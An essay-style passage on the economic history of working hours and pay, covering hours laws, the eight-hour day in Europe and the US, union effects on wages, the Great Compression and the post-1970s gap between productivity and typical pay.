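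When mines switched to an eight-hour day, daily output fell almost in proportion to the cut in hours. This suggests that miners had previously worked longer days, contrary to one mine operator's claim that the eight-hour day changed nothing because miners had always come and gone as they pleased and had never worked much more than eight hours. The drop also means that fatigue mattered less underground than the 1880 factory estimates would imply. The shorter day was expensive for mine owners at first, but better technology made up the lost output fairly quickly.

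The eight-hour day became nearly universal in soft-coal mining only during the First World War, almost twenty years after the Illinois strike. That delay is some of the best evidence from before 1930 that a union could win shorter hours well before market forces produced them. It is less clear why the nonunion mines finally followed, because their owners were short of workers, worried about the union and expecting the government to step in at the same time.

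## Whether hours laws cut hours or followed them

The eight-hour day took almost twenty years to spread through American coal mines, and a law could have brought it to all of them on the same date. But a law that comes after most employers have shortened their hours can get credit for a change that strikes or scarce labor had already caused. The best evidence that a law itself shortened the day comes from places where hours had not been falling before the law, then fell for the workers it covered but not for similar workers it left out.

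### Limits for women and children

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 limited children under 13 in textile mills to nine hours a day and teenagers to twelve. A second act, in 1847, set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. Neither act limited men's hours, but mills that depended on women and teenagers could not easily keep running after they went home, so men's days often got shorter too. Parliament passed the 1847 act during a slump, when many mills were already running short days. Once trade recovered, some owners ran their machines longer by employing women and teenagers in relays. Parliament ended this in 1850 by setting the hours between which women and teenagers could work, and in exchange lengthened their legal day to ten and a half hours. The use of relays suggests that the 1847 act held hours below what those owners would otherwise have chosen.

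American laws were easier to avoid. The general eight-hour laws that eight states passed after the Civil War had the same contract loophole as the early ten-hour laws, and Whaples reports that hours fell in only a few places afterwards.

Later state laws had more force but covered few people. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down New York's ten-hour limit for bakers, and in 1908 it upheld an Oregon limit for women, so states mostly regulated the hours of women and children. These laws covered 4 percent of American employees in 1900 and 12 percent in 1920. Scheduled factory hours fell by more than eight a week over those two decades. The laws could explain much of that drop only if they also shortened hours for many workers they did not cover.

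Goldin (1988), in *Maximum Hours Legislation and Female Employment*, found that state laws limiting women's hours went with slightly shorter schedules in 1920, for men as much as for women. One possible explanation is that men and women in a mill kept the same hours, as they did in Fall River. Goldin prefers the explanation that states passed these laws where workers of both sexes already wanted shorter hours, which they then won in the tight labor market of the First World War. She also found that stricter laws did not reduce women's share of factory jobs.

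Doepke, Foerster and colleagues (2025) disagree about the motive, arguing that men supported special laws for women mainly to protect themselves from competition for jobs. If so, many voters who backed the laws were not trying to shorten the working day in general. In both accounts, the laws played only a small part in the overall fall in American hours.

### Votes and commutes

Comparing countries gives a wider range of laws and political systems. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) compiles figures from 1870 to 2000 for a group of European countries and for the United States, Canada and Australia. Europeans started with the longer work year, but their hours fell 0.53 percent a year, compared with 0.36 percent in the other three countries. In the mid-1970s Europeans began working fewer hours than people in those countries.

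Huberman and Minns estimate that between 1870 and 1900 a 10 percent rise in wages shortened the workweek by about 1 percent, or 35 minutes. Union membership, which was still low, made no measurable difference, but wider voting in Europe did. Voter turnout in 1880 was 20 percent in the Netherlands and 65 percent in France, and on their estimate the Dutch workweek would have been about two hours shorter with French turnout. That result is statistically weak, significant only at the 15 percent level rather than the usual 5 percent. A separate estimate for yearly hours up to 1913 is significant at the 5 percent level.

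How the vote shortened the week is unclear. Many countries passed their hours laws only after 1900, when the weekly data end, so those laws can't explain the weekly result. Workers who were organized and prosperous enough to win the vote may also have been able to win shorter hours from their employers.

Belgians worked almost 400 hours a year more than Americans in 1870 and about as many by 1913. Huberman and Minns say that universal male suffrage in 1893 led to laws that shortened the workweek. But Belgium did not limit adult men's daily hours in any industry until 1911, and then only in coal mines, so most of the fall in hours must have had other causes.

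Huberman and Minns also ask why Americans worked longer than Europeans at the same level of income. Income per person reached $5,000 in the United States in 1910 and in France in 1950, and at that income the American work year was 30 percent longer. They attribute the difference to longer commutes in Europe. The journey to work is the same however long the shift, so people who live far away prefer fewer, longer days, and may work less in total. Some Belgian workers before 1913 spent an hour and a half on the train each way. In a later comparison of car plants, a quarter of the workers coming into Birmingham, England, traveled more than 10 kilometers each way, while two thirds of those in Flint, Michigan, drove about 15 minutes and went home for lunch.

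Across all the countries, those with more land per person in 1870 tended to have longer work years in 2000, with a correlation of 0.68. Among the European countries alone, the correlation was only 0.12. The result therefore depends heavily on three former British colonies, and anything else they had in common could explain it just as well as commuting does. The comparison at equal incomes also compares the United States before the eight-hour day with France after it.

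Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, criticizes the version of this work that Huberman and Minns later published. He points out that Australia does not fit. Between 1870 and 1913, yearly hours fell by 578 in Australia, 417 in Europe and 196 in the United States, even though Australians already worked the shortest hours in 1870.

He also discusses New Zealand, another thinly populated country. From 1894 its arbitration system produced legally binding awards on pay and hours, and in 1901 a factory law set a 48-hour week. In 1936 a new Labour government made 40 hours the standard for almost everyone outside farming. Standard hours in the awards hardly changed from 1930 to 1935, then fell more than 10 percent by 1938. The average week people actually worked was shortest in 1978, at 36.4 hours. By 1995, soon after a law dismantled the award system, it was back up to 39.4.

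The timing in New Zealand supports Henning's claim that politics mattered. But standard hours only set the point at which overtime begins, so people may have worked longer than the awards suggest. Henning's own history also shows that some of the first British settlers worked an eight-hour day in the 1840s, before any law on hours. The colony later advertised the short day to attract migrants, as an employer short of workers would.

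### Nine hours underground

The Belgian coal law is a better test because it covered only some of the workers in one industry. A socialist deputy proposed it in 1903. The Catholic majority in parliament and the king opposed it, but in 1907 some Catholic deputies changed sides, and the prime minister, a mine owner, resigned. The law limited underground workers to nine and a half hours a day from January 1911 and nine from January 1912, but set no limit for above-ground workers.

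Germain (2025), in *Working time reductions and monopsony power*, used government records on 99 mining companies from 1903 to 1913. Before the law, 82 percent of underground workers had schedules of more than nine hours. The mining administration collected those schedules in 1900 and remarked in 1907 that they had barely changed since, so hours were not already falling before the law.

Germain compared the companies that had to change with those already at nine hours or less, and underground jobs with jobs on the surface. The law forced 86 percent of companies to cut their underground hours, by 9 percent on average. Their profits fell by about 70 percent in the first year, but the law had no measurable effect on profits after that. They took on 3.4 percent more workers, all of them underground. Affected miners' daily earnings fell 2.8 percent while their hours fell 6.7 percent, so their hourly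 pay rose about 4 percent.

The 70 percent figure is rough because the unaffected group had only 13 companies, which were about half the size of the others, and because mine profits swung widely from year to year. The evidence on hours is stronger, if companies obeyed the law. Germain assumes they did, and reports that workers filed few complaints and that recorded overtime came to less than two hours per underground worker per year.

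The miners had not been free to choose their hours, contrary to the simplest version of the growth view. A parliamentary commission interviewed workers and owners before the law passed. All the workers interviewed wanted a shorter day if hourly or daily pay was protected, and some wanted it even with a pay cut. The owners all opposed the law and threatened to cut wages.

### Who sets the hours and who sets the pay

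Germain uses a simple model to work out what an hours limit does to workers, depending on who decides what:

| | Competition sets hourly pay | The firm sets hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Workers choose their hours | They don't want a limit; hourly pay rises | They don't want a limit; hourly pay falls |
| The firm chooses the hours | They want a limit; hourly pay rises | They want a limit; hourly pay falls |

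Under competition, hourly pay equals what the last hour of the day adds to output. Suppose a miner's ninth hour adds $20 and the tenth, because of fatigue, adds $19. Cutting the day from ten hours to nine raises hourly pay from $19 to $20 but lowers daily pay from $190 to $180.

A firm that sets both pay and hours offers just enough to stop workers from leaving. Shortening the day to nine hours makes the job more attractive, so the firm can cut hourly pay, say to $18, and still keep its workers, who lose the full value of the extra free hour in wages. If workers choose their own hours instead, a firm with power over pay raises it to persuade them to work longer, and a legal limit on hours removes that reason to pay more.

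The mines chose the hours, and the change in hourly pay depended on the size of the company. In the smallest third, hourly pay fell 1.1 percent for each 1 percent that the law took off the day. In the larger companies it rose 0.65 percent. Germain thinks large mines had to hire so many people to replace the lost hours that they had to offer better pay to get them. He doubts that large mines faced more competition for workers, because other research has found that employers had power over wages throughout the industry.

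Germain concludes that the law left workers better off overall, because more of them had jobs and all the affected miners had more free time. But the smaller mines confirm one of the growth view's warnings, that if an hours law doesn't cover pay, an employer with enough power can take back some of the gain.

### The eight-hour wave of 1919

After the First World War, strikes and the fear of revolution spread the eight-hour day across much of Europe within a couple of years. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, made it an international standard, though Britain and the United States did not ratify it.

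Swedish Social Democrats proposed shorter hours in 1908, 1910 and 1913, and lost each time. Hunger riots and the Russian Revolution followed in 1917, and the unionized share of Swedish workers rose from 17 percent in 1910 to 38 percent in 1920. Bengtsson and Molinder (2016), in *The Effect of a Massive Wage Push on Income Distribution and Employment*, argue that the elite accepted an eight-hour law and votes for all adults to avoid a revolution. Parliament still rejected the hours bill at first, and passed it only after a new election and a promise to exempt firms with five or fewer employees.

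The average Swedish factory week fell from 64 hours in 1885 to 55 in 1919, then to 48 in 1920, when the law took effect. The law cut seven hours from the week in one year, nearly as much as the nine-hour fall over the previous 34 years. Swedish hours might well have reached 48 without the law, but at the earlier pace that would have taken until the 1940s.

Real hourly pay in industry and services rose about 50 percent between 1919 and 1921–22. Cutting the workday from ten hours to eight at the same daily pay raises hourly pay by 25 percent, so shorter hours explain only about half of the increase. Much of the rest probably came from the collapse in prices.

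Workers kept their daily pay because they had the power to insist on it. Engineering workers struck for two months in 1920 to protect the earnings of people on piece rates, and the strike ended in a compromise. The boom strengthened workers' position. In 1919 the metalworkers' union recorded 2,819 offensive rounds of bargaining and 16 defensive ones. In 1921, during a slump, it recorded 11 offensive rounds and 445 defensive ones.

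Some workers also lost their jobs because of the raise. Swedish companies that faced foreign competition could not raise prices to cover the higher wages, so they used more machinery and hired fewer people, and their profits stayed low through the 1920s. Companies that sold only at home recovered within a few years.

In Denmark, unions and employers themselves negotiated the eight-hour day for crafts and industry. The share of union members with an eight-hour day rose from about 5 percent in 1918 to 95 percent by January 1920. Gunnesmo and Hansen (2025), in *Labor-Market Effects of Introducing the 8-Hour Workday*, compared more than 60 groups of occupations whose hours fell by different amounts. In Copenhagen, each 1 percent cut in hours raised hourly pay by 0.4 percent and lowered weekly earnings by about 0.6 percent. In the rest of the country, hourly pay did not rise to compensate. Employment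 grew more in the occupations with the largest cuts, and in Copenhagen the new jobs went mainly to women and unskilled workers.

Stronger unions in the capital are one likely reason for the difference. About 45 percent of workers there were members in 1914, against 30 percent elsewhere. Gunnesmo and Hansen note that the provincial figures also combine many local labor markets, which could hide raises in some of them. In 1922 Danish employers demanded longer days and a 15 percent wage cut. The unions kept the eight-hour day but lost the dispute over wages.

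### Thirty hours, then forty

American working hours fell much faster in the Depression than any law had cut them. Factory workers averaged 48 hours a week in 1929 and 34 in 1934. About half of employers had shortened hours by 1932, mostly because they had too few orders and preferred to spread the work rather than lay off more people.

Labor leaders wanted a legal limit of thirty hours a week to share out the remaining jobs. Soon after Franklin Roosevelt took office in 1933, the Senate passed Hugo Black's bill for a thirty-hour week by 53 votes to 30. William Connery sponsored it in the House. Roosevelt first supported the idea, then turned against it. He disliked a clause that banned imports made by people working more than thirty hours, and business leaders had warned him that the limit could be disastrous.

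He backed the National Industrial Recovery Act instead, under which each industry wrote a code for wages and hours. About half of the employees under these codes got a forty-hour limit, and nearly 40 percent got a longer one. Gunnesmo and Hansen concluded that shorter hours in Denmark meant more jobs but smaller weekly paychecks, and they report that Price Fishback and colleagues reached similar conclusions about the 1933 cuts.

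The Supreme Court struck down the codes in 1935. In 1938 the Fair Labor Standards Act set a national minimum wage and, in the industries it covered, required employers to pay time and a half after forty hours a week. The law followed a drop in hours that had already happened, at least in factories, where the average week was still under 38 hours in 1940.

The overtime rule makes long weeks more expensive but does not forbid them. When orders were plentiful during the Second World War, factories lengthened the week and paid the premium. Employers can sometimes avoid the extra cost by lowering the base rate. Suppose a job pays $1,100 for a 50-hour week, or $22 an hour. If the employer cuts the base rate to $20, 40 ordinary hours pay $800 and 10 overtime hours at $30 pay $300, for the same $1,100. The minimum wage prevents this for the lowest paid, and a union contract or fear of losing staff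 may prevent it for others.

### Why American hours stopped near forty

After the war the factory week settled at around forty hours, even though pay kept rising. The overtime rule helps explain why employers preferred forty hours to forty-five, but not why the week didn't fall to thirty-five, since employers were free to offer that.

Employers had a reason not to cut hours, because benefits such as health insurance cost the same per worker however long the week is. A health plan that costs $120 a week per worker adds $3 to each hour of a forty-hour week and $4 to each hour of a thirty-hour week. Workers who wanted shorter hours would have needed to push for them.

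American unions were near their greatest strength in the decade after World War II, so union weakness can't explain why hours stopped falling then. Union leaders sometimes announced a new campaign for shorter hours, but according to Whaples they found that most workers didn't want one. Weaker unions may help explain why hours did not start falling again in the 1980s.

The best-known evidence that workers preferred higher pay to shorter hours comes from Kellogg's, where most departments had voted by 1957 to give up the six-hour day. About a quarter of the workforce, mostly women, still had it. In later interviews, workers talked about keeping up with the neighbors, and several men said their wives didn't like having them around the house. The fear of unemployment had also faded, and with it the feeling that working long hours meant taking someone else's job.

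Those votes are strong evidence because the workers had experienced the shorter day. But each department voted as a group, so a majority could end the six-hour day for women who wanted to keep it. Management was also pushing for longer shifts. Whaples warns that the interviews, which the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt conducted decades later, may reflect how people had come to justify their choices.

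The workweek's stop at forty hours looks less complete when vacations and holidays are counted. Yearly hours per American employee fell from 1,908 in 1950 to 1,704 in 1979, or 10.7 percent, while productivity roughly doubled. Boppart and Krusell's estimate implies a fall of about 13 percent, so the growth view fits those three decades reasonably well. It fits Western Europe less well. Yearly hours in twelve countries there fell 21.8 percent over the same period, although faster growth accounts for part of the difference.

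### Taxes or unions

By 1979 Europeans and Americans worked almost the same number of hours a year, and Europeans then kept cutting theirs. Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that higher taxes were the reason. If an hour of work is worth $30, a worker who pays 40 percent in tax keeps $18 of it, and one who pays 60 percent keeps $12, so the second worker gives up less by taking the hour off.

High taxes also make people poorer, though, and poorer people may work more. Prescott's argument therefore depends on governments returning the money through pensions, health care and other benefits, so that households lose little income overall but still keep less of the pay from each extra hour. It also requires that people change their hours substantially in response to how much they keep.

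Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote argued in 2005 that unions and labor regulation explain most of the gap between European and American hours. Data on vacations support their argument. Huberman and Minns calculate that Germany's longer vacations and public holidays accounted for 45 percent of the difference between German and American yearly hours in 2000, and the shorter German workweek for only about 5 percent. Most of the rest came from differences in the share of people who worked. High taxes give each person a reason to work less, but European laws and union contracts give everyone several weeks of paid leave. The United States has no legal minimum. Taxes may still explain some of the difference in how many people work at all.

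Huberman and Minns find that stronger unions were associated with shorter workweeks between 1970 and 2000. But they doubt that either taxes or unions can fully explain the difference in hours, because Americans were already working more than their incomes would predict around 1900, when taxes were low and unions weak. Their objection assumes that people everywhere respond to higher pay in about the same way. Henning doubts this, because workers who already have an eight-hour day may have less interest in cutting hours further. The effects of unions and taxes are also hard to separate, because countries with strong unions tend to have high taxes.

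### Five European reforms

Between 1995 and 2007 five European countries lowered the standard week, the point at which overtime usually starts. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, studied all five:

| Country | Year the change took effect | Standard week | Employees affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1997–98 | 44 to 40 hours | over 60% |
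| Italy | 1998 | 48 to 40 hours | 18% |
| France | 2000 | 39 to 35 hours | 80% |
| Belgium | 2003 | 40 to 38 hours | 33% |
| Slovenia | 2003 | 42 to 40 hours | 21% |

Italy's law cut the legal limit the most, but it mostly followed earlier reductions, since union contracts had already brought most people well below 48 hours. In Portugal, contracts had already put about half the workforce at or below the new limit. The French law changed far more people's hours, and the government reduced employers' payroll charges to help pay for it.

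Batut and colleagues compared industries where many people worked longer than the new standard with industries where few did. Yearly hours per worker fell about 1.3 percent more in the first group. They estimate that employment fell by 2 to 3 percent, which could be due to chance, but they can rule out an increase large enough to replace the lost hours. Unlike the Belgian mines in 1911 or Danish industry in 1919, the industries that lost hours did not share the work among more people.

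One possible reason is pay. Danish and Belgian workers lost part of their weekly or daily earnings when their hours fell, which kept down the cost of hiring others. In Portugal, France, Belgium and Slovenia, monthly pay mostly stayed the same. A French worker who went from 39 hours to 35 on the same salary got an hourly raise of about 11 percent. The estimated rise in hourly pay in the more affected industries was only 1.5 to 1.8 percent, which could also be due to chance. The comparison misses part of the raise because the less affected industries also cut some hours on full pay.

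## What moved American pay between 1900 and 2019

The United States has yearly figures on factory pay, hours, output and union membership from about 1900, so economists can check which of them moved together. They can't compare covered workers with those left out for the whole rise in American pay, as studies of a single hours law can. Pencavel (2023) found that manufacturing production workers earned almost seven times as much an hour in 2000 as in 1900, after inflation and counting benefits, and worked almost fourteen fewer hours a week. Over long periods their pay followed union membership more closely than productivity, though that finding depends heavily on the 1930s and 1940s.

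### Fifteen years at a time

Pencavel divided 1900–2019 into eight periods and worked out the average yearly change in each, in percent (the last row follows from his fitted lines):

| Period | Real hourly pay | Productivity | Union density | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1914 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.3 | −0.7 |
| 1915–1929 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 1930–1944 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 1945–1959 | 2.6 | 2.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
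| 1960–1974 | 1.8 | 2.9 | −1.3 | 0.1 |
| 1975–1989 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −4.0 | 0.3 |
| 1990–2004 | 0.7 | 4.2 | −2.9 | 0.0 |
| 2005–2019 | −0.4 | 0.5 | −1.6 | 0.2 |

Across the eight periods, real pay growth has a correlation of 0.37 with productivity growth and 0.74 with growth in union density. With only eight points, the 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

Each result depends on one period. Dropping 1930–1944 lowers the correlation with union density to 0.47, and dropping 1990–2004 raises the correlation with productivity to about 0.73, calculated from the table. Computer makers helped raise manufacturing productivity in the later period, but their gains went mostly to customers, so that period is a poor test of whether employers shared gains with their workers.

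The years 1930–1944 are also unusual. Consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933 while money wages changed little, which raised the real pay of everyone who kept a job. Most of the growth in unions came later in the period, so a fifteen-year average doesn't separate the effect of falling prices from that of unions.

### Year by year

Pencavel used yearly figures for 1898–2019, which give 122 observations instead of eight, to estimate how pay growth varied with union membership and productivity, holding unemployment constant. Pay grew about 1.2 percentage points faster in years when union membership grew 10 percent. It also grew about 0.7 points faster when union density was 10 points higher. Productivity growth of 1 percent went with only 0.1 percent more pay.

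When Pencavel split the record at 1980, the union measures mattered before that year but had no detectable effect afterwards. That doesn't show that unions had stopped mattering, because union density fell in 33 of the 40 years from 1980 to 2019 and rose in only two, which leaves almost no years of union growth to compare with the rest. Pencavel points instead to the whole period, in which density fell from 18 to 6.5 percent and real pay barely rose, from $11.17 an hour to $11.74 in 1982–84 dollars. But two trends over the same period amount to little more than a single observation.

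Pencavel (2024), in *Accounting for the Growth of Real Wages of U.S. Manufacturing Production Workers*, splits the years around 1949 and gets a different pattern. These are the changes in pay that went with a 1 percent rise in each measure:

| | 1898–1948 | 1949–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | −0.06% (could be zero) | 0.36% |
| Union density | 0.11% | 0.05% (could be zero) |

The growth view fits these figures better after the Second World War, and the union view fits them better before it. Pencavel says he can't explain what changed in the late 1940s.

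In one of his calculations, the union estimates imply pay growth of 1.64 percent a year at average levels of union growth and density, even with productivity growth set to zero. Actual pay growth was 1.70 percent. The estimates can't be a complete account of cause and effect. Unions can win workers a larger share of output, but pay can't keep rising for a century in factories where output per hour stays the same. The union measures probably also reflect other things that set apart the decades when union density was high.

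Scarce labor is an obvious possible explanation for the link between unions and pay, since unions grow in booms. Pencavel allows for this by holding unemployment constant in one paper and factory output in the other, and the link remains. Neither perfectly measures how hard employers found it to hire, though, and the early unemployment figures are estimates.

Pay might also follow productivity only slowly, in which case yearly changes would miss the link. Pencavel checked this by adding earlier years' productivity growth and by averaging over five-year blocks, and neither changed his conclusions.

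Another worry is that he adjusts pay by consumer prices, while productivity depends on the prices of what factories sell. For 1987–2019 he could use producer prices instead, and the estimated effect of productivity was 0.13, with a margin of error that easily includes zero. This check is noisy because producer prices swing with the cost of oil and other materials.

In *Three Wages and Two Prices*, Pencavel (2025) studies all business outside farming from 1948 to 2019. A 1 percent rise in productivity was associated with about 0.4 percent more pay, whichever price index he used to adjust for inflation. Union density was associated with faster pay growth only when he used consumer prices. Both calculations start from the same dollar wages and differ only in the prices. Unions can hardly have changed the price of groceries relative to the price of computers, so part of the apparent union effect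 must be a coincidence of trends.

Law had one large, sudden effect on pay, in 1934, when industrial codes cut hours without cutting weekly pay. Pencavel estimates that the codes raised real hourly pay by 12 to 14 percent that year. He found that changes in the federal minimum wage had no effect on factory pay, which is unsurprising because most factory workers earned well above the minimum.

### Hours moved with unions, but mostly early on

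Between 1901 and 2019, hours growth was about 1 percentage point lower in years when union membership grew 10 percent. Pay growth made no measurable difference to hours.

The union link is strongest in 1901–1919, which has only 19 observations. Union density was highest at the end of that period, during and just after the First World War, when immigration had collapsed and factories were short of workers. Pencavel's estimates control for factory employment but not immigration. Whaples, who could compare cities and industries, credited unions with only about a seventh of the wartime fall in hours.

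Higher pay went with shorter hours only in 1920–1937, when a 1 percent rise in pay went with hours about 0.36 percent shorter. The margin of error is wide enough to include no effect. H. Gregg Lewis, who attributed the shorter workweek to rising pay, also thought the Depression, which falls in this period, would distort the relationship. From 1938 to 1979, faster pay growth went with slightly longer hours.

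Yearly figures are a poor test of Lewis's argument, because the income effect should work over decades, while hours and pay both jump in booms. But the fifteen-year periods give it little support either. Across them, pay growth has a correlation of −0.27 with hours growth and −0.49 with union density, and neither is reliably different from zero.

Leaving out 1930–1944 strengthens the correlation with union density to −0.93. Unions grew fastest in that period, but the workweek was no shorter at the end than at the start, because wartime overtime had replaced the short weeks of the Depression. Leaving the period out therefore removes the strongest evidence that union growth didn't always shorten the week.

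### The 1935 act and the threat to nonunion employers

Much of the union growth in these figures followed the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act. It set up a legal procedure for workers to choose a union and banned the company-run committees that employers had used to keep unions out. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1937, and union membership grew 38 percent that year, the fastest rise between 1898 and 2019. During the Second World War the government let unions enroll new hires automatically at firms with defense contracts and take dues from their paychecks. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act took back some of the Wagner Act's protections, including those for foremen's unions. By 1953 about a third of employees outside farming belonged to a union.

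Pencavel thinks unions raised pay for many workers who weren't members. At International Harvester's Wisconsin Steel Works, workers had no contract with the United Steelworkers but routinely got the wages and benefits the union had won elsewhere. Albert Rees and George Shultz, who studied Chicago's labor market, concluded that "the price of remaining nonunion may be to offer union wages".

A broader 1987 study by Barry Hirsch and John Neufeld compared production workers with similar schooling, age and location. It found that pay was higher in more unionized industries, by almost as much for nonunion workers as for union members. The threat effect would produce this pattern, but unions may also have organized the industries that could afford to pay well, where nonunion workers would have earned more anyway.

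### The Great Compression

During the Great Compression, from the late 1930s to the late 1940s, the gap between high and low pay in the United States narrowed sharply, and it stayed narrow for about a quarter of a century. Workers at the bottom and middle gained more than those at the top, so the period is relevant to how productivity gains were shared as well as to how large they were.

Pay gaps narrowed in the 1940s, and there are several rival explanations. War production made less-skilled workers scarce, and from 1942 wage controls held back raises while letting the lowest paid catch up. Schooling spread, so people with diplomas became less scarce and their pay advantage shrank. Unions grew at the same time. Controls alone can't explain why the gaps stayed narrow long after the government lifted them. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who think schooling mattered most over the century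 as a whole, wrote that the narrowing in the 1940s "went far beyond what can be accounted for by market forces alone".

Union contracts often narrowed pay gaps. If everyone gets 20 cents more an hour, a worker on $1 gets a 20 percent raise and a worker on $2 gets 10 percent. Pencavel found in *Wage Differentials, Bargaining Protocols, and Trade Unionism* that some mid-century contracts gave equal raises in cents and others gave equal percentage raises, and that on balance the raises reduced inequality.

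William Collins and Gregory Niemesh (2019) estimated how exposed each local labor market was to the growth of unions, based on how far each industry had unionized and the area's mix of industries in 1940. They compared this exposure with changes in local pay and concluded that unions played an important part in the compression of wages. Because the method infers local union membership from the industries present, it can confuse the effect of unions with anything else that happened to those industries during the war.

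Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, measured union membership directly, using more than 500 opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, that cover about 980,000 people. The government did not ask about membership in its main household survey until 1973, but pollsters had asked people since the late 1930s whether anyone in their household belonged to a union.

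Union households had family incomes roughly 10 to 20 percent higher than similar nonunion households in almost every year from 1936 to the 2010s. Families with less schooling gained more, and so did nonwhite families for most of the period. In the middle of the century, union members also came from more disadvantaged groups. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling made a person about 5 percentage points less likely to live in a union household, while today it makes almost no difference. Unions at their peak were therefore raising the incomes of people who would otherwise have been lower in the income distribution.

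Farber and colleagues estimated how much this mattered in three ways, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all households have the same income and 1 if one household has everything:

| Method | Unions' share of the fall in inequality, 1936–1968 | Unions' share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Union households only | 24% | 10% |
| National figures over time | 35% | 21% |
| Comparing states | 14–17% | 12–15% |

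The calculation for union households estimates what the income distribution would have been if they had been paid like similar nonunion households. It leaves out any effect unions had on other workers. The national figures include that effect, but they also include the effects of whatever else changed as unions rose and fell, and Farber and colleagues treat them as an upper limit. Comparing states removes causes that affected the whole country equally, such as a new technology available everywhere.

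They then looked for union growth that local conditions had not caused. Some states gained many union members through the Wagner Act's elections and the big strikes of 1935–1938, and some received far more defense contracts in 1940–1945. Where these events raised union density by 10 percentage points, labor's share of the state's income rose by about 3.3 points and the share going to the top tenth of earners fell by 6.2 points. These states did not diverge from the others in later decades. Defense spending in the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions, had no similar effect, which makes it harder to credit war production alone for the earlier changes.

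This is the best evidence that unions helped cause the compression, but it rests on 47 states and two unusual events. War contracts also raised demand for less-skilled workers. Farber and colleagues compare 1938 with 1947 to exclude the war years, but the effects of scarce labor could have outlasted the war. They urge "extreme caution" in applying the results to other periods.

Other studies find little or no wage gain when they compare workplaces where a union narrowly won an election with those where it narrowly lost. Farber and colleagues reply that narrow wins are not typical, because workers who expect a union to do a lot for them vote for it by a wide margin. That is plausible, and it also means workers in a newly organized workplace today may gain less than the average union household did in 1950.

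The estimates of unions' share of the fall in household inequality from 1936 to 1968 range from a seventh to a third. Schooling, the war and other factors account for the rest.

### How large the gap since the 1970s is

The Economic Policy Institute's best-known chart shows productivity and the median worker's pay rising together until the 1970s, then diverging. In *Identifying the policy levers generating wage suppression and wage inequality*, reposted on Angry Bear, the institute's economists Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens attribute the gap to higher pay at the top and labor's falling share of income.

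Critics say the chart overstates what employers withheld. Counting only wages would exaggerate the gap between productivity and pay, but the institute's measure already includes employer-paid health insurance and pensions, so the price adjustment and the choice between mean and median pay matter more.

In Pencavel's 2025 figures, productivity in business outside farming grew 1.92 percent a year from 1980 to 2019, while average hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, grew 1.00 percent. About two thirds of the difference comes from using different price indexes for productivity and pay, and one third from labor's falling share of income.

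The American Enterprise Institute (2024), a free-market think tank, argues that American pay has tracked productivity for at least 95 years. But it agrees that the median worker's pay kept up with productivity only until the early 1970s and has risen much more slowly since. So the two institutes disagree more about why the typical worker's pay fell behind than about whether it did.

Pay grew, though slowly. Economic Innovation Group's *The American Worker Project* (2024) finds that typical wages have outpaced the cost of living overall, although housing takes up a larger share of pay than standard statistics show.

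### Whether pay still responds to productivity

Pay can fall further behind productivity even while responding fully to changes in productivity growth. If productivity grows 2 percent a year and pay grows 1 percent, and those rates then rise to 3 percent and 2 percent, the gap keeps widening even though pay growth has risen by as much as productivity growth.

In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that between 1973 and 2016, when productivity growth was 1 percentage point faster, average and median pay both grew 0.7 to 1 point faster. Pay for production and nonsupervisory workers grew 0.4 to 0.7 points faster. A 2021 paper they wrote with Jacob Greenspon found a similar but somewhat weaker link in Canada.

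Their estimate for average pay is well above Pencavel's 0.4. A likely reason is that they averaged growth over several years, which gives pay time to catch up, while he used single years. Both results support a link between productivity and pay, and neither supports the claim that pay stopped responding after the 1970s.

This is mildly encouraging for pay under AI, since it suggests that faster productivity growth would probably have raised typical pay even with the weak unions of recent decades. But Stansbury and Summers also concluded that something unrelated to productivity growth was holding typical pay down at the same time.

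### What held typical pay down

Automation is one possible cause of the gap between productivity and pay. If new machines were widening the gap, it should have widened fastest when productivity was growing fastest. Stansbury and Summers found little sign of that pattern in postwar data on labor's share of income or the ratio of mean to median pay. Their test would miss machines that replace workers while adding little to output, so it counts against the simplest version of this explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

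Trade fits the experience of factory workers better. Manufacturing production workers' real pay grew 0.12 percent a year from 1980 to 2019, against 1.00 percent for everyone in nonfarm business, including managers. Import competition may have lowered factory pay. The surge of Chinese imports can't have started the stagnation, though, because it came after 2001, some twenty years after factory pay stopped growing. Cheaper imports also lowered the prices workers paid.

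Dominant firms could hold pay down by charging customers more, which shrinks the part of sales that goes to wages, or by facing fewer rivals for their workers. Either effect on average pay would show up as a fall in labor's share. That fall accounts for only a third of the gap since 1980, and most of it came after 2000. Dominant firms are therefore a better explanation for the years since 2000 than for the 1980s and 1990s, unless they also widened pay differences among workers.

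The American Enterprise Institute blames differences in how much workers produce. It also blames slower growth in men's pay as the economy shifted to services and men lost the premium they had once earned as sole breadwinners. But economists can seldom observe what each worker produces, and inferring it from pay assumes that employers pay people what they add to output, which is the point in dispute.

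There is better direct evidence that the decline of unions affected pay, but it suggests a modest effect. Farber and colleagues attribute 10 to 21 percent of the rise in household inequality since 1968 to union decline. In *The Impact of Deunionization on the Growth and Dispersion of Productivity*, Dosi, Freeman and colleagues simulate an economy in which union decline alone slows growth in pay and productivity and widens differences among firms and workers. The simulation shows only that union decline could have had these effects.

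These causes are also hard to separate. A company that can move production abroad or replace its staff with machines has less to fear from a strike, so some of the damage that trade and automation did to pay may have come through weaker bargaining. Some of the damage attributed to union decline may also have started with trade and automation, since unions lost members when imports and machines closed the plants where they were strongest.

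## Whether tight labor markets raise pay without unions

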